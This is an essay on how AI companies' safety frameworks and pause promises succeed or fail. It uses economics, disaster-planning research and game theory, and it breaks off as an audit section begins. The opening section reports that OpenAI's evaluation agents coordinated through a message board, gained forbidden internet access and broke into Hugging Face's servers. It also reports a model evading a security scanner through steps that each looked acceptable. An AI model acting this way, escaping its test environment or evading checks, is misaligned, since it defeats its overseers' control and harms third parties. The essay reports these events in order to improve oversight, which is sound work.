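An OpenAI team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Security staff closed one route and rebuilt the software, and the evaluations resumed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. Hugging Face announced the attack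 on 16 July. OpenAI's first security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the agents had started running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI already had automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but they were not running on these evaluations. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated the monitors on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest activities, and had not applied them to everything that used tools. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

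OpenAI had also left out protections that its customers' models have, partly because it wanted to see the models' full hacking ability. It later found that adding the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during these exercises. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident. Still, the company apparently had tools that could have stopped the agents and wasn't using them.

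### A rule for the wrong stage

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only for a Critical model, and OpenAI was first unsure whether a model was Critical in August, when it was assessing Astra. For a less capable research model that would never be sold, the rule required none of the protections OpenAI had left off, so OpenAI could probably have followed it fully and still had the same incident.

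The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gave prominence to the risk of misaligned models in internal use. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed this but called the proposed safeguards inadequate. Collman and colleagues saw a similar gap in Anthropic's 2025 policy, which had standards for deployment and security but none for training.

Waiting until release to add safeguards makes sense if the danger comes from malicious customers, since they can't reach the model before then. But a model that acts on its own can do harm as soon as it has tools and a way out of its test environment. An if-then commitment increases this risk because it calls for safeguards only after a test shows they are needed, and in July the test itself caused the harm.

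Evaluations before deployment can also miss problems that appear only once a model is in use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published the day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks exposed kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. In one case, the model got around a security scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable, although nobody would have approved the whole sequence. OpenAI paused internal use and built new tests from the failures.

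By 18 August, OpenAI had concluded it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" its framework. It had paused some training and extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "aspirational" and said a framework to codify the practice was still in progress. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections separately for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

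These changes cover the stage that failed in July, but they don't show that OpenAI can identify the next gap before something goes wrong there.

### Plans for disasters nobody can handle

A plan can cover the right danger at the right stage and still be impossible to carry out. *Mission Improbable* (1999), by the sociologist Lee Clarke, examines plans for nuclear accidents, nuclear war and giant oil spills, and calls many of them "fantasy documents". The planners had no realistic way of handling the disaster, but the plans served as symbols of control. Clarke's argument doesn't require the planners to be lying, and they may well believe in their plans.

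Reviewing the book, Guillén (2001) considers its main contribution to be the idea that these documents turn uncertainty into risk that looks acceptable. Planners do this by likening a rare disaster to a familiar one. For example, an electricity company knows how to restore power after a storm, so it adapts its storm plan for a nuclear accident, even though the two events have little in common.

Clarke's research began with the tanker *Exxon Valdez*, which hit a reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound on 24 March 1989 and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. Alyeska, a company owned by seven oil firms, was responsible for the immediate response and had a 248-page plan. *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (Clarke, 1989) compares the plan with what happened.

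| | Alyeska's scenario for a large spill | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 200,000 barrels | 260,000 barrels |
| Weather | Light winds and good visibility | Calm for two days, then winds of 70 miles per hour |
| Floating barriers | Around the ship within five hours | The barge that carried them had been unloaded, which cost ten hours |
| Chemicals to break up the oil | Probably on site within 9 to 17 hours | 4,000 gallons available, nearly 500,000 needed |
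| Coordination | Flawless | Apparently nobody was willing to make important decisions alone |

Alyeska expected crews to recover half the oil at sea. During the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico, Clarke wrote that no response to a spill on open water had ever recovered even 20% (*Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*). The planners had taken assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where cleanup can work, and applied them, with little change, to a large one.

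No crew, however fast, could have followed the plan, because it needed over a hundred times more chemicals than Alaska had. Anyone could have found this out before the accident by comparing the plan with the stock in the warehouse. Some people involved thought the plan was sound and the execution poor, since faster crews might have surrounded the oil while the sea was calm. Clarke accepts that there is some evidence for this.

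A reader can apply the same check to a safety framework by listing the people, equipment and money each promised action needs and asking whether the company has them today. OpenAI's isolated test environment would have passed a simple version of this check, because it existed and OpenAI had tested it. The environment still failed, because the agents combined flaws that nobody knew about. This seems similar to Alyeska's mistake of trusting a barrier too much in severe conditions because it had worked in milder ones.

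A promise to halt is more likely to be feasible, because every developer knows how to stop a training run. But someone must still notice the danger, and the developer must have enough money to stop. Anthropic's first policy included a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Collman and colleagues found that Anthropic had later removed this promise and that none of the other four frameworks they reviewed included one.

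### Who decides when the text runs out

Economists have a theory of why no document can cover everything. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart set out its central argument in 1986, and Hart developed it with John Moore in 1990. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every situation, describing them all would cost too much, and a court couldn't always tell which one had occurred. Real contracts therefore have gaps, and whoever holds the "residual rights of control" decides what happens in them. In this theory, owning something largely consists of holding those rights.

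Suppose a factory has a contract to buy 1,000 parts a month, and a new product then requires a different part that the contract doesn't mention. If the supplier owns the machines that make the parts, it can refuse to make the new one or demand a high price. If the factory owns them, it can order the change. The same contract leads to different outcomes depending on who controls the machines.

The less predictable the future is, the more decisions a written plan leaves open, and the more it matters who makes them. Under a safety framework, the developer usually makes them, because it owns the model, wrote the framework and can amend it. Unlike a supplier changing a contract, the developer needs no customer's consent to change a voluntary framework.

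In July, for example, OpenAI had to decide whether to resume its evaluations after the outage. The people making the decision lacked information that another team had held since May. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about which concerns staff must escalate, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Such rules are valuable because they work for dangers that nobody has listed.

Some economists think the theory overstates the importance of unforeseen events. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that, under certain conditions, parties who can't describe future events can write as good a contract as if they could, provided they can foresee what each might gain or lose from those events. This suggests that a framework should define a trigger by the result and leave the cause open. "Stop if any model reaches a system it has no permission to use" would have applied in May,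 even though nobody had imagined the message board.

### Fixed rules and flexible ones

A fixed rule leads to the wrong decision when circumstances differ from what the plan assumed, as happened with OpenAI's rule about stages. It can also be too cautious. If OpenAI had been required to keep every customer safeguard on during tests, it would have learned much less about what its models could do. A flexible rule avoids these mistakes but lets the company that wrote it reach whatever conclusion suits it. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI calls its framework a "living document". That is sensible for a new science, but it leaves outsiders unsure what they can count on.

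An invented example shows when each kind of rule does better. In it, 100 projects are all too dangerous to continue, and the table gives the number that go ahead anyway.

| | Predictable progress | Surprising progress | Surprising progress and a close race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a fixed rule | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| At the developer's discretion | 6 | 6 | 13 |
| If both must permit the project | At most 2 | At most 6 | At most 10 |

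Surprises make a fixed rule work less well, which is the usual argument for flexibility. But if progress is also fast and competitive, a developer loses more by stopping and is more likely to talk itself into continuing. So unpredictability alone doesn't determine whether a fixed rule or flexibility is better.

Requiring both the written rules and the developer's judgment to permit a project lets through at most as many dangerous projects as the better of the two would alone, but it also stops more harmless ones. A developer can get most of the safety benefit by treating its written rules as a minimum and keeping the discretion to be stricter.

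### Rules for changing the rules

Scheduled reviews are the easiest remedy to adopt. They would catch a rule that slowly goes out of date, but the trouble at OpenAI developed faster. Roughly 46 days passed between the first sighting of forbidden internet access and the break-in. A review every six months would have had about a one-in-four chance of falling within that period, and a quarterly review about a one-in-two chance. The reviewers would also have needed to hear what the other team had seen.

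A review after every near miss seems more useful. The outage came a week before the break-in. If a rule had barred evaluations from resuming until somebody explained what the agents were doing, the developer might have found the message board. Reviews would take a lot of work if minor faults counted as near misses, so the developer would have to limit them to certain events, such as unauthorized access.

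Another proposal is that outsiders should approve changes. An early version of METR's comparison of safety policies found that the three developers it covered had said only that they intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards. Requiring approval would make it harder for a developer to weaken a rule just before it applied. But approval may not make a plan workable. In Alaska, every regulator involved had approved the oil spill plans. State officials had even insisted that Alyeska include a large spill in its plan, but they accepted a two-page scenario and a statement that such a spill was "highly unlikely". An outsider who approves an unworkable plan after only reading it can make it look more trustworthy. For approval to be worth much, outsiders need the power to test equipment and question staff.

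Requiring approval for every change would also delay improvements. OpenAI extended its monitoring within weeks of the incident, and making it wait for a committee would have helped no one. This is a good reason to let developers tighten rules freely but loosen them only after a notice period or with outside consent. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly recommends that governments agree on safeguards now and strengthen the rules as capabilities evolve.

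This one-way arrangement gives developers a reason to write weak rules at the start, because they know they can't easily relax them later. It can also be hard to tell whether a change tightens or loosens a plan. OpenAI's 2025 revision removed persuasion but gave more attention to misaligned models, so whether it was looser overall depends on which danger the reader fears more. It helps to judge each clause separately and count any change that permits something previously forbidden as a loosening.

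Even a single clause can be ambiguous. Turning on every safeguard during hacking tests makes the model less likely to escape, but it also makes the developer more likely to underestimate its abilities. A developer could avoid this tradeoff by leaving the model's abilities unrestricted and strengthening the isolation and monitoring around it, which is roughly what OpenAI now does.

If the notice period for loosening a rule is too short, a developer can change the rule in the middle of testing. With 30 days' notice and tests that take two months, for example, it can see an unwelcome early result and loosen the rule before the final result arrives. Keeping the old rule for models already in training or testing would prevent this. Developers would also need an exception for rules that turn out to be harmful, perhaps one that expires after a month unless an outsider agrees to extend it.

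None of these remedies covers how to respond when something unforeseen happens, but OpenAI's new monitoring rule does. If the most serious kind of alert goes off and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity, without first having to find the situation on a list. The rule still depends on the monitors detecting something and on employees being willing to interrupt expensive work.

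### What planning leaves behind

Defenders of planning can reply that a wrong plan is still worth writing, because planning produces trained people, equipment and habits that help in a different emergency. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* praised the first version for such benefits, including safety drills, a dedicated team and a decision-making structure. According to Guillén, Clarke also accepts that realistic planning has reduced the damage from several disasters.

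The July incident partly supports this reply. OpenAI had monitors it could extend, security staff who traced the intrusion within a day of the alert, and an incident plan it could improve. A company starting from nothing would probably have taken much longer. Alyeska's planning had given it far less to work with, since the barriers were off the barge and there weren't enough chemicals.

Planning can also do harm if it makes people less watchful. Guillén points out that Clarke sometimes treats fantasy documents as having no effect on daily work and sometimes argues that they reduce vigilance and learning. Guillén suspects that the second view is right but thinks the book doesn't establish it. At OpenAI, concentrating monitoring on the supposedly riskiest work may have made the unmonitored evaluations seem safer than they were, though underestimating the model would explain the lack of monitoring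 just as well.

A company also loses capacity when people leave or it reorganizes, and the text of its framework may not change. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. An outsider can't tell who is right by reading the framework. Dated records of drills, including who took part and what went wrong, would be much better evidence that the people and equipment in the plan are still there.

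## Would keeping the promise pay?

A company can have the right rule, trained staff and working equipment and still decide not to stop, because stopping may look far more expensive when the time comes than it did when the company made the promise. Economists call this time inconsistency. The best policy to announce in advance is no longer the best one to follow once others have acted on the announcement.

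*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the problem with a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build houses there, so it announces that it won't build levees to protect them. But builders can see that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the government's best choice, so they build, and the government pays for the levees. The government may have meant what it said and foreseen every consequence, but by the time it decides whether to build levees, refusing can no longer discourage anyone from building houses. Governments avoid the same problem with patents. Once somebody has invented a product, letting everyone copy it would do the most good, but few people would invent anything if they expected that. Governments therefore fix the length of protection beforehand. Without a binding rule, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*,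 the public may stop believing announcements.

A promise to pause AI development brings most of its benefits early, by attracting recruits, reassuring governments and perhaps encouraging rivals to promise the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that these benefits are worth 3 to a company, that a pause would cost it 5, and that it has a 40% chance of having to pause. The promise is worth making because its expected cost is only 2. But if the company does have to pause, it has already received the benefits, and only the cost of 5 remains. Even if its values haven't changed, it would then want to break the promise, unless doing so would lose it future trust worth more than 5.

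A company may reverse a promise because it discovers that the promise was a mistake, which is different from time inconsistency. One test is whether the company would have made the promise in 2023 if it had known everything it knew later. Karnofsky, who helped design if-then commitments and later joined Anthropic, would apparently say no, since he writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that unilateral commitments to pause were never a good idea. Outsiders will find such a claim hard to check, because a company that wants to escape a burdensome promise also has a reason to call it a mistake.

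### Tying one's own hands

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling looked at how people make such promises believable. A kidnapper who has lost his nerve would like to free his victim, and the victim would gladly promise not to go to the police, but both know the victim will have no reason to keep that promise once free. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, who could reveal it if the victim broke the promise. This vulnerability helps the victim because it makes the promise believable. Schelling likewise counts the right to be sued as an advantage for a company, since it lets the company make promises that others can rely on.

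An AI developer could bind itself in similar ways. It could deposit a large sum with an outside body and forfeit the money if it trained a model past a threshold without safeguards. It could also give the power to stop a project to somebody who wouldn't profit from the next model. Leading developers have mostly done neither. Anthropic has taken a modest step in this direction by requiring its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve some decisions that rest on comparisons with rivals, but the Trust can't veto a change to the policy.

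### A game of two developers

How much a developer loses by keeping a promise also depends on what its rivals do. Suppose two developers, A and B, have each promised to hold back dangerous models. Each must decide whether to keep its promise without knowing what the other will do. The numbers show how good every outcome is for each company.

| | B keeps its promise | B breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
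| A keeps its promise | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A breaks its promise | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Whatever B does, A does better by breaking its promise. If B keeps its promise, A gets 4 by breaking and 3 by keeping. If B breaks, A gets 2 by breaking and 1 by keeping. The same is true for B, so both break and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the AI industry. Many people in the industry describe their position similarly. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a statement that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief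 scientist according to Fortune (2026), asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

A penalty can change the result. Suppose a developer that breaks its promise is caught with probability p and then loses 2. If B keeps its promise, A can expect 4 − 2p from breaking and 3 from keeping, so keeping is better only if p is more than one half. If B breaks its promise, A can expect 2 − 2p from breaking and 1 from keeping, so the threshold is the same. In general, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed the gain from breaking, which is 1 here. With a penalty of 10, a detection rate just above 10% would be enough.

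Now suppose there is no penalty, but both developers get 5 if both keep their promises, perhaps because they fear an accident that would ruin them both. If B keeps its promise, A gets 5 by keeping its own and 4 by breaking it, so A keeps it. If B breaks its promise, A still gets 2 by breaking its own and 1 by keeping it, so A breaks it too. A promise of the form "we will hold back if you do" can therefore work without enforcement, because neither developer wants to break it while the other is keeping it. In the original game it would fail, because A would do better by breaking its promise and getting 4 while B kept its own.

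Even with the better payoff, each company needs some confidence in the other. If A thinks B will keep its promise with probability q, A can expect 1 + 4q from keeping its own promise and 2 + 2q from breaking it. Keeping it is better only if q is more than one half. Two developers that both want restraint could therefore still race because each doubts that the other will keep its promise.

Unpredictable progress can upset these arrangements. A penalty that was large enough when a company made its promise may be much too small by the time the company has to keep it. Suppose a breakthrough raises the payoff for breaking alone from 4 to 6. In the original game, breaking would then gain 3, so a penalty of 2 would be too small to protect mutual restraint even if every breach were detected. In the second game, the conditional promise would fail too, because 6 is more than 5.

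Developers also face each other repeatedly, which gives them more reason to keep the promise if they can see each other's breaches. Suppose each would respond to a breach by never holding back again. A developer in the original game then gets 3 every round by keeping its promise, or 4 once and 2 from then on by breaking it. Keeping the promise is worthwhile if the race has at least an even chance of continuing for another round. If the first breach yields 6 instead of 4, that chance has to be at least three in four. The threat of retaliation is weakest when the stakes are highest, because a company that expects its next model to settle the race has little reason to worry about later rounds.

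### Would pausing alone make things worse?

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a claim about everybody's safety, and assessing it requires a different calculation from the game, which covers only the companies' own interests. In the game, a company that keeps its promise alone gets the worst outcome for itself.

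Suppose two developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe over the next year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%. If one developer pauses, the total risk falls unless the pause raises the other's risk to 9.75% or more. The remaining developer might become more dangerous by taking on the first one's customers and staff, but its risk would have to almost double to cancel out the benefit of the pause.

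Anthropic's argument is stronger if the developer that pauses is much safer than the other. If the careful developer's risk is 2% and the careless one's is 10%, the combined risk is 1 − 0.98 × 0.90 = 11.8%. The pause would then backfire if it raised the careless developer's risk by about a fifth, which is easier to imagine. But a promise to pause takes effect when the developer's own model has become dangerous and its safeguards are not ready, which is when a figure like 2% is hardest to believe.

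The length of the pause matters too. A developer that is three months ahead can stop for two months and still be ahead. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for a slowdown, so it probably had more room for a short pause than its argument implies. The argument is stronger against an open-ended halt, after which the company might no longer have the models it needs for its safety research.

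Supporters of a pause by a single company hope it would also serve as a warning, because a company would be unlikely to give up so much money without a reason. Karnofsky thinks this could work in some circumstances, but in February 2026 expected that a pause would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its competitors raise money. Karnofsky adds that the leader of a race is the most credible party to offer a draw. In June, Anthropic proposed something like a draw. According to Quartz, the company said that a credible slowdown would need several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The company also warned that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous". This promise depends on demanding conditions, and nobody had to give up anything to propose it.

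### The case for escape clauses

Karnofsky's 2024 essay on if-then commitments argued for making early promises conditional, because if only responsible developers follow the rules, irresponsible ones may take the lead. Karnofsky suggested letting a company stop following its commitments if someone who wasn't following them was close to building more capable models. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, METR recommended a similar clause in 2023, but a company that used it would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was doing so and that its scaling was no longer safe.

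In the second version of the game, this kind of clause has little downside. It protects a developer from being the only one to hold back, and it gives the developer no reason to break its promise while its rival is keeping its own. The clause can also lead to promises that nobody would otherwise make, because a developer that would never promise to stop alone might agree to stop with others.

The clause becomes weaker as the number of competitors grows. If a developer has four rivals and each is 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The developer would then have an excuse to continue about a third of the time. It would also judge for itself whether a rival was close. METR's condition about telling the government helps here, because the company would have to admit publicly or officially that it was doing something dangerous. Karnofsky would now tone down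 such strong language, partly because tests have given ambiguous results.

A conditional promise also does nothing to restrain a rival that doesn't want mutual restraint. Karnofsky rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the industry in 2026, because some companies not far behind the leaders would see another developer's pause as an opportunity. One way to represent such a company is to give it a payoff of only 1.5 if both developers hold back, since that would leave it permanently in second place. It would rather both raced, which gives it 2, so offering to stop if it stops won't persuade it. A penalty of 2 wouldn't be enough either, even if violations were certain to be detected, because breaking the agreement alone would still leave it with 4 − 2 = 2, which is more than 1.5.

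American competition law creates another obstacle. A developer that pauses on its own faces little antitrust risk, but an agreement between competitors is the key element of a case under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, as Lawfare explains. Lawfare discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a safety test pauses work on it and notifies the others, who then pause work on similar models until the danger is under control. The legal risk is greater if the companies commit themselves more firmly, but a firmer commitment is also more useful to a developer unsure whether its rivals will keep their word.

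Karnofsky's broader objection to rigid promises is that a safety policy should get the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain", and one that demands huge sacrifices for modest gains may lose support inside the company. Karnofsky also thinks a breakable promise can be useful, because falling short of it in public is embarrassing. In the game, embarrassment is a small penalty, which can make a company keep promises that require little sacrifice. This may explain why Anthropic's old policy led to better filters against biological weapons, which took work from many departments but did not stop the business, while the company dropped its promise to pause. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the policy's higher security standards in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be the same.

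### The Race to the Top

Amodei argues that competition can also encourage caution. In the November 2026 essay on pacing the frontier, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the media can have a similar effect. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top". It would change companies' incentives, because a company that broke a promise would lose some of its best applicants and customers.

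There is evidence that this has worked for some safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks within months of Anthropic, and Anthropic notes that some companies have since added biological-weapons filters similar to its own. A developer can copy these measures while continuing to build and sell models. A promise to stop is much more expensive to keep, and developers seem to be weakening such promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found weaker or missing pause commitments at four leading developers, which they called "moving the goalposts". Companies that copy the leader's good practices may also follow it when it weakens its commitments.

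Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top works better for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate", so getting others to race toward them doesn't justify encouraging a race toward more powerful AI as well. He also questions the recruiting argument, because applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may say they care about whatever it is known for, which could mislead its rivals about what the best people want.

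Amodei's proposals suggest that example has limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps: giving outside evaluators access close to an employee's, coordinating the speed of progress among companies in democratic countries, and coordinating with other governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Amodei wrote that the other two needed coordination, some of which would need government support because of legal obstacles. A company in the original game would also make small sacrifices alone and make larger ones only if others did their part.

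### Did the companies create the race?

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios (*Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, 2026) that developers had brought the race on themselves by stalling broad regulation for years. He said it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. In terms of the game, they resisted the penalty that would have made keeping their promises worthwhile for everyone.

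Amodei gives a different account in another essay. When AI still looked like an ordinary consumer product, few policymakers wanted to regulate it and nobody knew exactly which rules would be needed, so Anthropic and many other safety advocates supported measures that would keep options open and help governments react quickly later. That seems a reasonable defense of modest proposals in the early years. It is weaker for any company that opposed even modest proposals, and Tegmark's charge covers the whole industry.

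Even if Tegmark is right about who is to blame, a promise made by one company alone is no easier to keep. But his charge does suggest a useful check on conditional promises. A company that says it would stop if its rivals stopped should welcome a workable law requiring all of them to stop in those circumstances. A company that only wants an excuse to continue would lose it under such a law. Opposing a particular bill proves little, because the bill may be badly written, but a company that opposes every version and offers no alternative gives outsiders some reason to doubt its promise.

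### Costly signals

Supporting such a law would be a costly signal, an action that a sincere company can afford more easily than an insincere one. Suppose being trusted is worth 5 to any developer. Publishing a pledge costs almost nothing, so careful and careless developers both do it, and the pledge doesn't help anyone tell them apart. Delaying a model for a month might cost a careless developer 7 but a careful one only 3, because the careful one needed much of that time to finish its safeguards anyway. Only the careful developer would gain by delaying, so a delay is evidence that a developer is careful.

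By this standard, the early promises to pause were weaker signals than the Federation of American Scientists suggested when it called them costly. They would have become costly mainly if a company had kept them under pressure or suffered badly for withdrawing them. Anthropic received plenty of criticism when it dropped its promise in February 2026, but investors don't seem to have minded. In late May it raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation, according to Quartz. This suggests that the penalty for retreating was small compared with the sums at stake. It doesn't show that the retreat was good for business, because investors had many other reasons to buy.

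Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labeled the company a supply chain risk. Axios reports that OpenAI announced a deal with the department hours later, so the refusal cost Anthropic business and a rival was ready to profit from it. But Anthropic's app also rose to the top of Apple's download charts, which probably offset part of the loss. The refusal is decent evidence that Anthropic will give up some revenue for a principle, but it leaves open the much larger question of whether the company would stop developing its main product.

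Withholding a model is harder to interpret. Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model publicly in April 2026, saying that it was too good at finding software flaws. In June, days after filing confidentially to list its shares, the company called for a way to slow AI down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that skeptics saw such announcements as business strategy. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa did not think the June statement was "a genuine call to slow down". A warning that a product is dangerously powerful can impress investors, and if it does, it costs the company less than it appears to. The warning may still be true, but it is poor evidence that the company is sincere.

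Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that the company sometimes does the right thing when it hurts in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances have left it no choice. A list of these decisions, with what Anthropic gave up in each, would help settle the matter, especially if it included the times Anthropic chose revenue instead.

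### What makes stopping more expensive

A pause costs a developer more as its business grows. A startup with few customers loses little by delaying a model. A large developer can still sell its existing models during a pause, but some customers will leave if a rival releases a better one. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports an interview in which Amodei acknowledged struggling to balance safety with commercial pressure. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause a week after that report.

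Spending commitments make losing customers more harmful to a developer's finances. Suppose a developer takes in 100 a month, owes 80 for computing power and spends 15 on everything else, leaving a profit of 5. If a pause cut its revenue by a tenth and it could cut its computing bill by a tenth too, it would still make 90 − 72 − 15 = 3. If a long contract fixed the bill at 80, it would lose 5 a month. Such a contract resembles the commitments Schelling described, in which people limit their own options, but it commits the developer to carrying on. A reader judging whether a developer could afford to stop should therefore look at how much of its spending it can cancel and how long its cash would last if revenue fell.

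Selling shares adds pressure to meet investors' expectations. Karpf notes that Anthropic, while preparing its stock market listing, was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. People who buy shares at a price that assumes such growth lose money if the company slows down. At a valuation of $965 billion, a fall of one tenth would cost shareholders about $97 billion. Once the company was listed, they would see the loss within minutes, and employees who own shares would lose money too. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have some freedom to put its mission ahead of profit, but they would have to do so while the share price was falling.

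Financial pressure might also make a government hesitate to support a slowdown that it would otherwise favor. About 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and a record third of the country's wealth depends on the same shares, according to Axios.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry once tried a collective promise without penalties. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. The American industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program that required all its members to adopt ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices on matters such as pollution and emergency planning.

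The codes specified which procedures companies should have, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress once a year. The codes didn't require outside checks of the results. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company for persistent violations but had never done so, partly because antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors can impose on each other.

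King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether Responsible Care worked by examining whether its members were improving faster than other companies. They used the US government's inventory of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected for a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

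King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than nonmembers. Companies that were dirtier than their peers had been more likely to join, and in the simpler analysis members improved more slowly. In a stricter analysis, which controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. King and Lenox therefore advised caution about saying the program did harm, but were more confident that it did not help. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement that had little to do with its promise.

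The main weakness of the study is that companies chose whether to join. If they joined because they found it hard to cut pollution, that difficulty might explain their slow progress and make the program look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by using facts about a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. For example, local pressure on a New Jersey plant might lead its owner to join without directly affecting pollution at the owner's Louisiana plant. They studied 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and again found no reduction on average. In some versions of the analysis, membership raised toxic air pollution relative to plant size by 7–9%, which would cancel more than a year of the average plant's progress.

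*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists three problems that can undermine such programs: poor performers may join to improve their image, members may neglect work that nobody checks, and other companies may benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. By 2002, the chemical industry had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security program with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle (2002). Neither study covers the results of those changes, so their findings apply only to promises without outside checks or penalties.

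The comparison with AI is closest for promises about procedures, such as having a safety team or publishing a framework. It is weaker for a promise to stop at a defined threshold, because Responsible Care contained no such promise. The studies measured routine pollution, because serious accidents are too rare for this kind of analysis, so they don't show whether the program made another Bhopal less likely. AI safety frameworks are mainly meant to prevent disasters of that kind. Researchers could measure pollution at thousands of plants using public records, but no such record exists for dangerous AI capabilities, so neglect would be easier to hide.

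King and Lenox contrast the chemical program with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American reactor operators police one another. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, considered it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members than the chemical program, regulation limited competition between them, and a government agency backed it. The institute twice shared its assessment of a plant with that agency, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Like nuclear power, frontier AI has only a few leading companies, but they compete much harder than the reactor operators did.

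## Auditing whether past promises were kept

A developer's incentives suggest which promises it will be tempted to break, but checking whether companies kept past promises gives more direct evidence. By the end of 2024, companies had made enough promises for researchers to start checking.

The auditor first divides the promise into single actions. "We will test our models and publish the results" contains two, and a company might do only one. The auditor then decides what evidence would show that the company had taken each action, collects that evidence and scores each action. A second person scores the same actions independently. If the two often disagree, either the promise or the scoring rule is unclear, and the result depends heavily on who did the scoring.

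### The White House commitments

The largest audit so far covers eight commitments that companies made to the White House. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed them in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments, and nobody was responsible for checking them.

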